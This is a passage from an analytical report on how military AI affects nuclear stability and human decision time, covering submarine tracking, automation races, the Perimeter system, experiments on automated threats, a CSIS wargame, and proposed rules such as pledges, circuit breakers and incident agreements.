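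Geist and Lohn report that, in a RAND model of this problem, an attacker would need three 475-kiloton or five 100-kiloton warheads from submarine-launched missiles to be confident of destroying one launcher after a ten-minute flight. One or two nuclear-armed cruise missiles could do it if launched from close by. With flight times of a few minutes, even conventional weapons might be enough. This would make the threat more believable, since a government is more likely to order a conventional strike than a nuclear one.

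The attacker would therefore have to move weapons close to the launchers, which the rival would probably notice. The opportunity to strike would also last only minutes, so the attacker would feel pressure to take it. A system built to gather information could make both sides rush to act.

Doubts about such an attack are mostly technical. Horowitz points out that the attacker would have to find all the launchers at once, pass their positions to the weapons and hit the launchers before they moved, against an enemy trying to hide them. Underwater drones are small and short of power, and signals travel badly through water. Tracking even British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known narrow waters, would take a very large number of sensors.

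An attacker also has to destroy nearly all of its rival's launchers. If it has an independent 95% chance of destroying each one, its chance of destroying them all is 36% against 20 launchers and 0.6% against 100, of which five survive on average. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute where Chernavskikh and Palayer work, likewise expects large and varied arsenals to remain fairly secure in the near term, while smaller ones, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan, may become more vulnerable.

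The owner of the launchers can also try to fool the tracker. Geist and Lohn describe a disagreement between two groups at one of three workshops that RAND held in 2017 on AI and nuclear security up to 2040. One group, mostly nuclear specialists, thought AI could learn to track an enemy's retaliatory forces. The other, which included a leading expert on fake images, thought states would be able to deceive such software, because nearly all machine learning can be deceived.

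### A tracker that only seems to work

These doubts do not settle the matter, because leaders act on what they believe about a rival's technology. Geist and Lohn argue that a tracking system only needs to look capable to be destabilising, and that one that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that already does. A state whose missiles were plainly exposed would have had to find another way to protect its deterrent, but one that merely suspects they are exposed may keep relying on them until a crisis, and then panic.

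The evidence that such fears change what governments build is stronger than the evidence that they lead to attacks. Geist and Lohn link Russia's heavy Sarmat missile to Russian anxiety about American threats to the country's mobile launchers. SIPRI thinks one reason for China's nuclear build-up is probably worry about American conventional weapons, which are likely to become more autonomous.

These two responses affect a crisis differently. Going from 20 launchers to 100 makes a disarming strike much less likely to succeed, so China's build-up may lower *D* again, even if it frightens India and the United States for other reasons. The Sarmat sits in a silo and carries several warheads, so Russia would be tempted to fire it before it was hit.

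A state might also feel secure again if it were confident it could fool the tracker. But the same skill could embolden an attacker that believed it could trick the other side's early-warning software into missing a first strike.

### The race for tempo

Fear of being slower creates much the same pressure as fear of being exposed. Robert Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, spoke of operating at "machine speed", which would let a force act before its opponent had finished deciding. That prospect gives the opponent a reason to speed up too.

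Suppose states A and B each choose whether to keep a slow human check on their weapons or automate it. Each pair of numbers in the table shows how good the outcome is for A, then for B.

| | B keeps the check | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the check | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A automates | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the check, A gets 4 by automating and 3 by keeping the check too. If B automates, A gets 1 by automating and 0 by keeping the check. A therefore does better by automating whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both automate and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had kept the check. This is another prisoner's dilemma, like the one between two militaries whose software is designed to win.

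The result depends on how much a state gains by being the only one to automate. The gain may be small if automated weapons cause accidents, or if the slower side could still retaliate after losing the first exchange. Suppose automating alone is worth 2 instead of 4. A then does better to keep the check if B keeps it, and to automate only if B automates. Either mutual restraint or a race can last, depending on whether the two sides trust each other. A should keep the check if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same. If being the slow side would be a disaster, worth −2 instead of 0, that threshold rises to 75%.

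It is hard to be that confident when a supervised weapon and an autonomous one may differ in only one software setting.

Restraint can also survive in the original game if the two states play it repeatedly and can see each other's choices. A state that automates first gets 4 once, but it loses overall if the other side then automates for good, because both then get 1 every year instead of 3. This might work for weapons that states deploy slowly in peacetime. It is of little help in the last hours of a crisis, when either side may think there will be no next round.

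The race can use up the time that AI saved. In the earlier hypothetical ten-minute alarm, faster software raised decision time from three minutes to seven. If the rival uses similar software to plan and launch its attacks faster, and the limit falls from ten minutes to six, decision time returns to three minutes. If the limit falls to four, leaders have one minute, less than before anyone had AI. They can't give the software up either, because detection and assessment would again take five minutes, leaving them no time to decide within a six-minute limit.

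Faster AI doesn't shorten a ballistic missile's flight time, so in a nuclear alarm the race for faster AI mostly shortens the warning before launch, while crews are still preparing. Conventional fighting has no such fixed minimum warning time.

### From a fast conventional war to a nuclear decision

Most military AI is not directly connected to nuclear weapons, but it can still affect the decision to use them. A government that is quickly losing a conventional war may consider using nuclear weapons sooner. Horowitz describes the fear of losing so fast that leaders have no time to make a reasoned nuclear decision, or are killed before they can. That fear could push a state towards launch on warning or letting commanders fire without asking.

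He adds, as a reason for doubt, that nuclear states already plan for conventional defeat, including under severe time pressure, so a fast collapse would not necessarily surprise them. This is a fair point, but it depends on planners having guessed the speed about right. A plan that allows three days for a front to collapse is much less useful if the collapse takes six hours.

Conventional and nuclear forces also share equipment, an overlap specialists call entanglement. American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and conventional attacks, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. SIPRI gives the example of a state using AI in a cyberattack on a space system that serves both conventional and nuclear forces. The attacker may be trying to win a conventional battle, but the other side could respond as if the attacker were disabling its nuclear deterrent.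 AI makes this worse if it leads the attacker to believe that such an operation is likely to succeed.

According to SIPRI, Ukraine has already carried out similar attacks several times, using drones with AI to strike Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar. None of these strikes led to nuclear use, which is evidence against the most alarming predictions. But Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of 2024 lists drone attacks among the air attacks that might justify a nuclear response. Ukraine's allies have to guess whether this is a real threshold or an attempt to scare them.

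### Permission to launch, and the Soviet Perimeter system

A leader who fears dying in the first minutes of a war can give other people permission in advance to launch nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, write that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave such permission for various circumstances. The leader then has less reason to rush, because retaliation no longer depends on firing before the warheads land. But more people can start a nuclear war, and some of them may know very little about what is happening elsewhere.

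In the Cold War the Soviet Union partly automated the handover of launch authority with a system called Perimeter. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In the version that Schwartz and Horowitz give, someone first had to switch the system on. It then used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost its link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. Horowitz adds that it would fire rockets to broadcast the launch order to the missile forces by radio.

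Perimeter kept a human in the loop. People often call it the "Dead Hand", but Geist and Lohn use that name for a fully automatic version, which the Soviet Union reportedly considered and rejected. They also cite Russian media reports that Perimeter still exists and uses some kind of AI.

Perimeter could have steadied a crisis by letting a Soviet leader who trusted it wait to see whether a warning was false, since his death would not prevent retaliation. Geist and Lohn accept that automatic retaliation is the best way to deter a surprise attack. But they call it "a recipe for disaster" in a crisis, when governments are moving nuclear forces to send signals.

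Perimeter's design was cautious, but an accidental nuclear explosion that also cut communications with Moscow would have met both of its conditions. The officer in the bunker was the last person who might have noticed that no other explosions had followed. Replacing that officer with software would save a few minutes at most, and the system was built so that retaliation would not have to be quick.

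Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need an automated response system because faster and stealthier weapons leave so little time to react. Their concern about time is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the system should be automated. American submarines can already retaliate after an attack. If the problem is that nobody may be alive to give the order, a government can name more successors or delegate the decision to other people.

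### Do secure states take fewer risks with AI?

Horowitz hypothesises that the more confidence a nuclear state has in its second-strike forces, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways. A state that fears losing its arsenal may accept unreliable software in exchange for speed, a risk that a confident state has little reason to take. He expects Russia, North Korea and perhaps Pakistan to be more interested in automation than the United States.

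He calls this an empirical question for the years ahead, but some evidence already exists.

| State | Confidence in its second strike | What it has done | Fits the hypothesis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | High | Chose not to develop its new B-21 as an uncrewed nuclear bomber | Yes |
| Russia | Worried about American missile defences and precision weapons | Announced Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that would steer itself | Yes |
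| Soviet Union, late Cold War | Feared losing its leadership in a first strike | Developed Perimeter but reportedly rejected full automation | Partly |
| China | Worried about American conventional weapons | Agreed with the United States in 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons | No |

American law is consistent with the bomber decision. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, the defence act for the 2025 financial year calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions.

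Russia is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it looks. It has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, which suggests it should feel secure. Horowitz attributes its interest in uncrewed weapons to its weak conventional forces, which may make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That is plausible, but the hypothesis cannot be disproved if observers infer a state's confidence from the risks it takes. Testing it requires separate evidence of how secure each government feels, such as internal assessments, which are secret.

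Horowitz also suggests that autocratic governments may favour automation because they distrust their own soldiers, who might refuse an order to launch. This explanation and the second-strike hypothesis predict the same behaviour from Russia and North Korea, so evidence from those two countries can't show which is right. China could help to separate both from a third possibility, that leaders of every kind dislike giving up control, because it made the pledge despite being autocratic and worried about its deterrent. But the pledge was easy to make, and nobody outside China can check whether it is kept.

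On balance, the hypothesis fits the public evidence, though that evidence covers only four cases. It implies that if American tracking software makes a rival less sure of its second strike, the rival becomes more likely to automate, and the United States would then face a more dangerous system.

### Threats that a machine would carry out

A state might also automate its nuclear weapons to coerce a rival. A threat to start a nuclear war over a small piece of territory is hard to believe, because carrying it out would probably be suicidal. Schwartz and Horowitz reason that this would not stop a machine. A leader who hands it the decision gives up the ability to back down, like a driver who throws away the steering wheel in a game of chicken, so the threat becomes easier to believe.

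They tested this with a story set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a member of NATO, and President Putin warns the alliance not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. Participants first read an ambiguous warning that did not mention nuclear weapons, then a version in which Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries. In some versions Putin would decide whether to launch, and in others an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO attack.

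The first study surveyed 800 members of the British public in September 2023.

| | After the ambiguous warning | After an explicit nuclear threat of either kind |
|---|---|---|
| Thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line | 35% | 56% |
| Supported using missiles or strike aircraft anyway | 54% | 45% |

Automation added to the effect. People who read about the automatic system put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. In the first group, 20% strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9% in the second.

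Some of that difference may come from the wording. The first study told people that "a computer—rather than Putin" would make the final decision, which rules out any override. A second study, with about 1,060 members of the public, dropped this sentence, and a third put the milder version to 117 members of the British Parliament. Schwartz and Horowitz say that all three studies gave at least some evidence that automated threats are more credible or more effective, but they call the evidence "somewhat inconsistent". This earlier account is safer to rely on than *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), which leaves out the caution and says that automated threats were more credible and made people readier to back down.

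In the story, British and American intelligence also confirmed that the automatic system existed and was on. A real government might not have that confirmation. A real leader could bluff about having such a system, and a rival that doubted the claim would have little reason to give in. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that this uncertainty could weaken the threat, and they chose to test a strong form of it.

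Explicit threats also worked against Russia's interests by making the public see it as more dangerous, favour higher military spending and become less willing to give up British nuclear weapons. In the first study, automating the threat did not significantly strengthen these effects. This is worrying because it suggests that a leader who has already decided to make a nuclear threat loses little by automating it.

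The experiments asked people whether they would cross Putin's line, but did not let them choose to destroy the launch system first, an option that could matter a great deal in a real crisis. Members of the public thought an automated system more likely to fire by accident, although the members of Parliament did not. A government that shared the public's fear would see a higher chance, *p*, of being attacked even if it did everything Putin demanded, which would strengthen the case for striking first. A threat meant to make the other side back down could therefore provoke an attack.

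### What 29 players can show

Fear of a rival's AI had little visible effect in a game that CSIS ran in early 2023 and described in *Algorithmic Stability*. The 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, advised the fictional Green State in a crisis with its nuclear rival, Purple State. Both states had a second-strike capability. The organisers randomly split the players into two groups that differed only in what they were told about Purple's AI. One group received an intelligence estimate of it, and the other learned that Purple had AI but not how capable it was or how Purple used it.

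Over three rounds, Purple first pressured a small ally of Green, then fired missiles at the ally's bases, and finally struck early-warning radars and airfields in Green itself. In the first round, players chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, economic, informational and military options. The groups showed no statistically significant difference in the kinds of response they chose or how forceful these were. They also did not differ significantly in which parts of Purple's military network they wanted to attack or how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation.

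CSIS takes this as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. But a sample of 29 can reveal only very large differences. Suppose that not knowing about the rival's AI raised the share of players who chose a forceful response from 40% to 60%, which would matter a lot in a real crisis. With groups of 14 and 15 players, the game would have had only about a one-in-five chance of finding a statistically significant difference. It would have needed nearly 200 players for an 80% chance. Even if half of each group had chosen force, the true difference could still have been as large as 36 percentage points in either direction.

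One statistically significant result came in the third round, when players who did not know about Purple's AI chose a more aggressive conventional response, though they stayed below the nuclear threshold. They argued that hitting harder would make up for what they did not know. This kind of effect is what one would expect from Schelling's argument, but the result needs to be replicated. CSIS made at least six comparisons, and six independent tests would produce at least one "significant" result about 26% of the time even if AI had no effect.

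The players' discussions show what experienced people worried about. Both groups wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and other sensors to the region, and both saw that Purple's software might misinterpret this as preparation for an attack. Both groups sent them anyway because they thought the information was worth the risk. Some players also feared that cutting Purple's communications would leave its software giving advice based on old data.

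The game's design made mutual fear less likely. Purple's moves followed a script, so Purple could not become more frightened because Green was frightened. Both sides also had secure retaliatory forces, and Horowitz hypothesises that AI does the least harm in that situation. The game compared known AI with unknown AI, so no group faced a rival without AI. In a harder test, two teams of real players would face each other, and one would learn halfway through that the other may have found its submarines.

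## Which rules and designs protect human decision time

Governments have mostly responded to concerns about faster machines by promising human control. But the test of each rule or design is whether it gives people more time to decide or only keeps a person formally present.

### Pledges about nuclear weapons

The United States made its clearest pledge in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy, when it promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Amoroso and colleagues see the major nuclear powers converging on that view, but those powers' public positions differ a good deal.

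| State | Public position |
|---|---|
| United States | Human in the loop for informing and executing the decision (2022); human control of the decision (2024) |
| Britain and France | Joined the United States in 2022 in a similar promise |
| China | Human control of the decision (2024) |
| Russia | Its doctrine gives the decision to the president |
| India and Pakistan | Each has a national command authority that decides |
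| North Korea | A 2022 law calls for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system |
| Israel | Does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons |

The last five states do not appear to have made an equally explicit pledge about AI. The North Korean law could refer to a machine or to officers with standing orders, but either way the leader would have no time to decide.

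Amoroso and colleagues list three uses of AI that nuclear states have not ruled out: identifying a launch from sensor data, detecting preparations for one, and selecting a response. The 2024 statement covers none of them. If software classified an attack as real and ranked the possible responses, a president who chose the first one would still have kept the pledge. The 2022 wording covers more, because "informing" a decision includes warning, but it also sets no minimum time for the decision. Neither promise changes the American timetable for a Russian attack, which gives the president seven minutes to decide.

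The pledges rule out a launch by a machine alone, which would leave humans no time to decide. But most of the states with the strongest reasons to automate have not made such pledges, and outsiders cannot verify that the states that have made them are complying.

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put part of the American pledge into law. Its draft defence act for the 2027 financial year would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The committee left out a ban on using AI for nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. Targeting matters because a president with seven minutes to decide can only choose among options that people or software prepared earlier.

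### What the Pentagon requires of autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, sets American policy on autonomous weapons. The current public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), provides guidelines meant to make failures rarer and less harmful. Designs must let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment", and senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and before deployment. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told reporters in 2023 that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense.

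Liang points out that "appropriate levels" has lacked a clear definition. A captain who switches on a ship's automatic gun for ten minutes may have used an appropriate level of judgement without seeing any of its targets. Another requirement does more to protect decision time. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator before continuing.

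The directive does little to regulate targeting software that leaves the final decision to a person. CSIS argues that software that merges sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon agreed, its reviews could cover the systems that produce long queues of recommendations.

It is unclear whether the directive changed in 2026. President Trump's memorandum of 5 June set an early September deadline for updating it, but no revised text appears to be public. The Pentagon may have issued one without announcing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April. In a letter a week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) asked Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or made it harder for commanders to exercise judgement.

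The targeting doctrine gives some reason for his concern. According to NDTV, it warns that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI but does not provide them.

According to a statement in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, apparently from the Pentagon, a human operator "has always been in the loop" under the directive. That is hard to reconcile with the directive's definition of autonomous weapons, which includes some that a supervisor can only override. The statement also assigns responsibility to the operator and the chain of command. That does not protect decision time, because an officer can be fully responsible for a strike after having only 20 seconds to consider it.

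The Senate draft is more specific. It would require that operators have a way to stop the weapon and enough data to monitor it, and that the system record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also collect reports of failures and near misses, which could be especially valuable because armed forces have so few failures to learn from. However, the Pentagon has proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would oversee testing, and the same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons.

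None of this was law by mid-November. The House passed its version of the bill in July, but Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version in protest over the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) still described the bill's future as uncertain after the elections.

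### Limits set by AI suppliers

Companies can also restrict what armed forces do with their models. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use". Anthropic, whose model Claude is part of the Maven targeting system, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Liang calls the Pentagon's response in February and March "unprecedented coercive actions". By about 1 October an appeals court had upheld Anthropic's blacklisting, according to a headline beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

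Constantin (2026), in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*, reports that the June memorandum also bars companies from disabling models the military has already deployed. One practical reason is that a commander cannot base plans on software that its supplier might switch off during an operation. Many people would also say that elected governments, not companies, should decide how a country fights. The best argument for letting suppliers set limits is that the developer knows its model's weaknesses and may be the only party able to refuse an unsafe use before the weapon is built.

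A limit on fully autonomous weapons keeps a person in the decision but doesn't give that person more time to decide. Claude's reported work in Maven, for example, already left approval to people. A supplier could do more to protect decision time while respecting the military's right to choose its targets, such as by letting the people who approve decisions open the original evidence quickly.

### The UN talks of November 2026

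The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, agreed in Geneva on 21 November to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Supporters of binding international rules had hoped for a breakthrough at the meeting. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that a group of government experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding.

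Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, but the proposal failed.

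Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons argue that the technology is moving faster than diplomacy and that rules will be harder to agree on once these weapons are common. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. It cites a resolution that 163 states backed in a UN committee in October.

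The United States has long argued that existing laws of war cover autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service also reports the argument that the country may have to develop them if its competitors do. That argument reflects the same fear of being slower than an opponent that drives the race for speed. A treaty could ease this fear only if the competitors joined and each country could verify that the others were complying.

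InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for talks outside the convention, where no single country could block a treaty. Campaigners took that route with anti-personnel mines in 1997. Many countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not, and Amoroso and colleagues note that some members have since withdrawn. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might discourage their spread and set a standard for other countries. It would do much less in a Taiwan Strait crisis if neither the United States nor China had signed it.

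### Automatic pauses

After the stock market crash of October 1987, the New York Stock Exchange introduced circuit breakers, which halt all trading when prices move too fast. Regulators added halts for individual shares after the flash crash of 2010. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law published a proposal by Brown, Gould and Hamilton for similar circuit breakers in war. Software would measure escalation using factors such as the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon involved. If the measure rose too quickly, autonomous weapons and AI decision support systems on all sides would pause or scale back offensive action. Surveillance would continue, so that commanders could see what was happening.

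In the model of two sets of weapons firing at each other, replies grew by 20% every ten seconds, and the fighting reached 8.9 times its starting level before people could stop it. A breaker set to trip when the fighting doubles would stop it after 40 seconds, at 2.1 times the starting level. Officers would then have the length of the pause to think.

No exchange can impose a circuit breaker on two governments, so Brown and his co-authors propose that arms treaties require one in every military AI system. They cite the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as a precedent, but its inspectors look for chemicals and equipment. A circuit breaker might be a few lines of software that a government could change after the inspectors left.

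A country does not need a treaty to install a circuit breaker that halts its own automated fire. If the rival's software only returns fire, it will then stop too, so the breaker could end an exchange that began with a mistake, though it would not stop a deliberate attack.

Officers can object that a pause can lose a battle. An attacker could stay just below the threshold, or trigger the pause and use it to advance. Brown and his co-authors reply that the measure could account for subtler aggression and that the rules could let defenders respond in proportion. They also accept that a pause may bring tactical defeats, because they consider these better than a wider war. Brown commands an infantry battalion, so he might have to fight under the rules he proposes.

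Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how likely a mistake is and what the battle is worth. Let *m* be the chance that the exchange began by mistake, *B* the cost of losing the battle and *W* the cost of a wider war. Suppose a pause always prevents the war if there was a mistake and always loses the battle if the attack is real. The pause is then the better choice if

*m > B ÷ (B + W)*

If the wider war would be 20 times as bad as losing the first battle, a pause makes sense once the chance of a mistake exceeds about 5%. If the two would be equally bad, the chance has to exceed 50%. A navy that expects to lose its carriers to the first salvo is closer to the second case. It could limit its losses during a pause by continuing to shoot down incoming missiles while holding back attacks on the ships that launched them.

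Battlefield circuit breakers are still only an idea, and Brown and his co-authors want the Pentagon's AI office to simulate them first. Trading halts have shown that a pause can break a feedback loop, but in a military crisis, either side could use the pause to move its forces.

### Limits on place, time and pace

A simpler method is to restrict where and for how long a weapon can operate. Amoroso and colleagues quote the ICRC's 2021 call for limits on duration, scope and scale so that people can supervise a weapon and intervene in time. If a drone may attack only within 5 km of its launch point and for 30 minutes, it will not attack a rival's ship 40 km away, and any attack it makes will come within half an hour of the human decision to launch it.

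However, these limits can create a new queue of decisions. If a commander wants 100 such drones available all day and someone has to renew each one's permission every half hour, that makes 4,800 decisions a day. The person renewing them would probably stop checking the situation before each renewal. Renewing permission for a whole group would be more manageable if the drones patrolled the same area.

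The record of automatic ship defences is the best evidence for tight limits, but it is indirect because those weapons also have an easier task.

A commander could set a minimum review time for each target on a list. A ten-minute minimum would let the four officers in the earlier example approve at most 192 targets a day, even if the software recommended 500. The commander would have to add officers or leave some targets alone, and could not clear the backlog by quietly shortening reviews.

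An officer can sit through a required ten-minute wait without reading anything. It may work better to require a specific check, such as opening the original image, before the system accepts an approval. Fleeting targets would need an exception, which commanders might overuse unless somebody counted how often they used it. A ten-minute minimum is also useless in a nuclear alarm, when the president has less time than that to decide.

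The closest historical example came after the false alarms of June 1980, when a change in procedure made American bomber crews wait for better evidence rather than for a set time to pass. The change was a sensible response, though nobody knows how many premature reactions it prevented.

### Extended meaningful human control

The British advocacy group Article 36 used the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 to distinguish real control over autonomous weapons from a token approval. Amoroso and colleagues extend the idea to decision support systems. In their view, a person has control only if the working conditions allow real judgement. The person must be able to catch the system's failures, answer for the result and make the moral choice about using force.

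Under one proposal, designers would build interfaces that slow down high-stakes decisions, warn users who may be relying too heavily on the software, and leave out distracting information. Armed forces would state who is responsible for what, from design to use. Training would teach "reflective skepticism", because knowing how to operate the software does not help an officer spot a bad recommendation. It would also address selective adherence, the habit of accepting advice only when it confirms what the user already believes.

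Of these measures, only the interface directly adds time. Training can help people use the time they have, and it may reduce automation bias. Clear responsibility could add time indirectly, because a commander who had to answer for 20-second reviews might allow longer ones. The interface proposal fits bombing campaigns better than missile warning, where minutes lost to a deliberate delay can't be recovered.

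Amoroso and colleagues did not test these measures, and they call for an inquiry into where military AI already undermines human control. The strongest experimental support comes from the Israeli targeting study, in which explanations were beneficial, but participants were not under pressure from a commander to produce 100 targets by evening.

They would prefer a binding treaty, with national doctrine and military manuals as the second-best option. The second looks more achievable. A state can give its officers longer to review a strike on a bridge without waiting for its rivals to do the same, because the delay does little harm. It will be much less willing to slow its response to a mobile launcher, which could drive away.

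### Talking to a rival

Moscow and Washington set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet officers watching the aircraft might have feared that the United States was joining the war.

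A hotline only works if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A call that goes through still comes too late for an exchange that lasts two minutes, but it can help in the hours afterwards, when leaders have to decide whether the other side meant to attack.

Rules agreed in advance could prevent some clashes between machines. Horowitz has proposed an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. That agreement required ships to stay clear of each other, signal their manoeuvres and not simulate attacks by aiming weapons at the other side. The two navies met every year to discuss violations.

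An agreement for autonomous systems might set minimum distances between drones and forbid them to point targeting radars at the other side's craft. In the hypothetical clash in the South China Sea, such a rule would have kept the American drone from pointing its radar at the Chinese boat, and its mistake might have led only to a false log entry. Each side could check compliance by watching the other's drones, without seeing their software, so these rules would be easier to verify than a promise about human control.

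American naval officials credited the 1972 US-Soviet agreement with reducing dangerous incidents. This is probably the best evidence for any measure between rivals, although relations were also improving at the time. The agreement did not end deliberate confrontations. In 1988 two Soviet warships bumped two American ones in the Black Sea to force them out of waters the Soviet Union claimed. An agreement on drones could likewise reduce misunderstandings but not stop a government that wanted a clash.

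In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. The two governments also agreed to a wider dialogue, Axios reported. They do not appear to have published what counts as an incident or whether the channel covers weapons. The channel could save time if technical staff on both sides could quickly explain a malfunction, but there is no public record yet of anyone using it in a crisis.

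### Giving up launch on warning

Ending reliance on launch on warning would add more time to a nuclear decision than any other measure. A president who did not plan to launch the land-based missiles before they were hit could wait for ground radars to confirm an attack, and then for the expected time of impact. By the end of the 32-minute alarm of 3 June 1980, a leader who had waited would have known that no warheads had landed.

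If the attack were real, the United States would probably lose many of its land-based missiles, and perhaps its president. It would then need surviving submarines, working communications, and successors who could order a launch. Defenders of prompt launch also fear that an enemy would be more tempted to attack if it knew the missiles would stay in their silos.

In 2013 the Obama administration told the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launch under attack, but the United States kept the option. China and India went without prompt launch for decades, and no rival attempted a disarming strike on either. This is some evidence that a country can safely go without prompt launch, although other things may have deterred an attack. The Pentagon now reports that China is moving towards launch on warning.

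As a smaller first step, a government could keep the ability to launch promptly but stop planning or training to depend on it. Rivals could not easily verify the change, but it would help the president during a false alarm because staff would present waiting as the normal choice. AI that seemed able to find missile submarines would make even this step harder to take.
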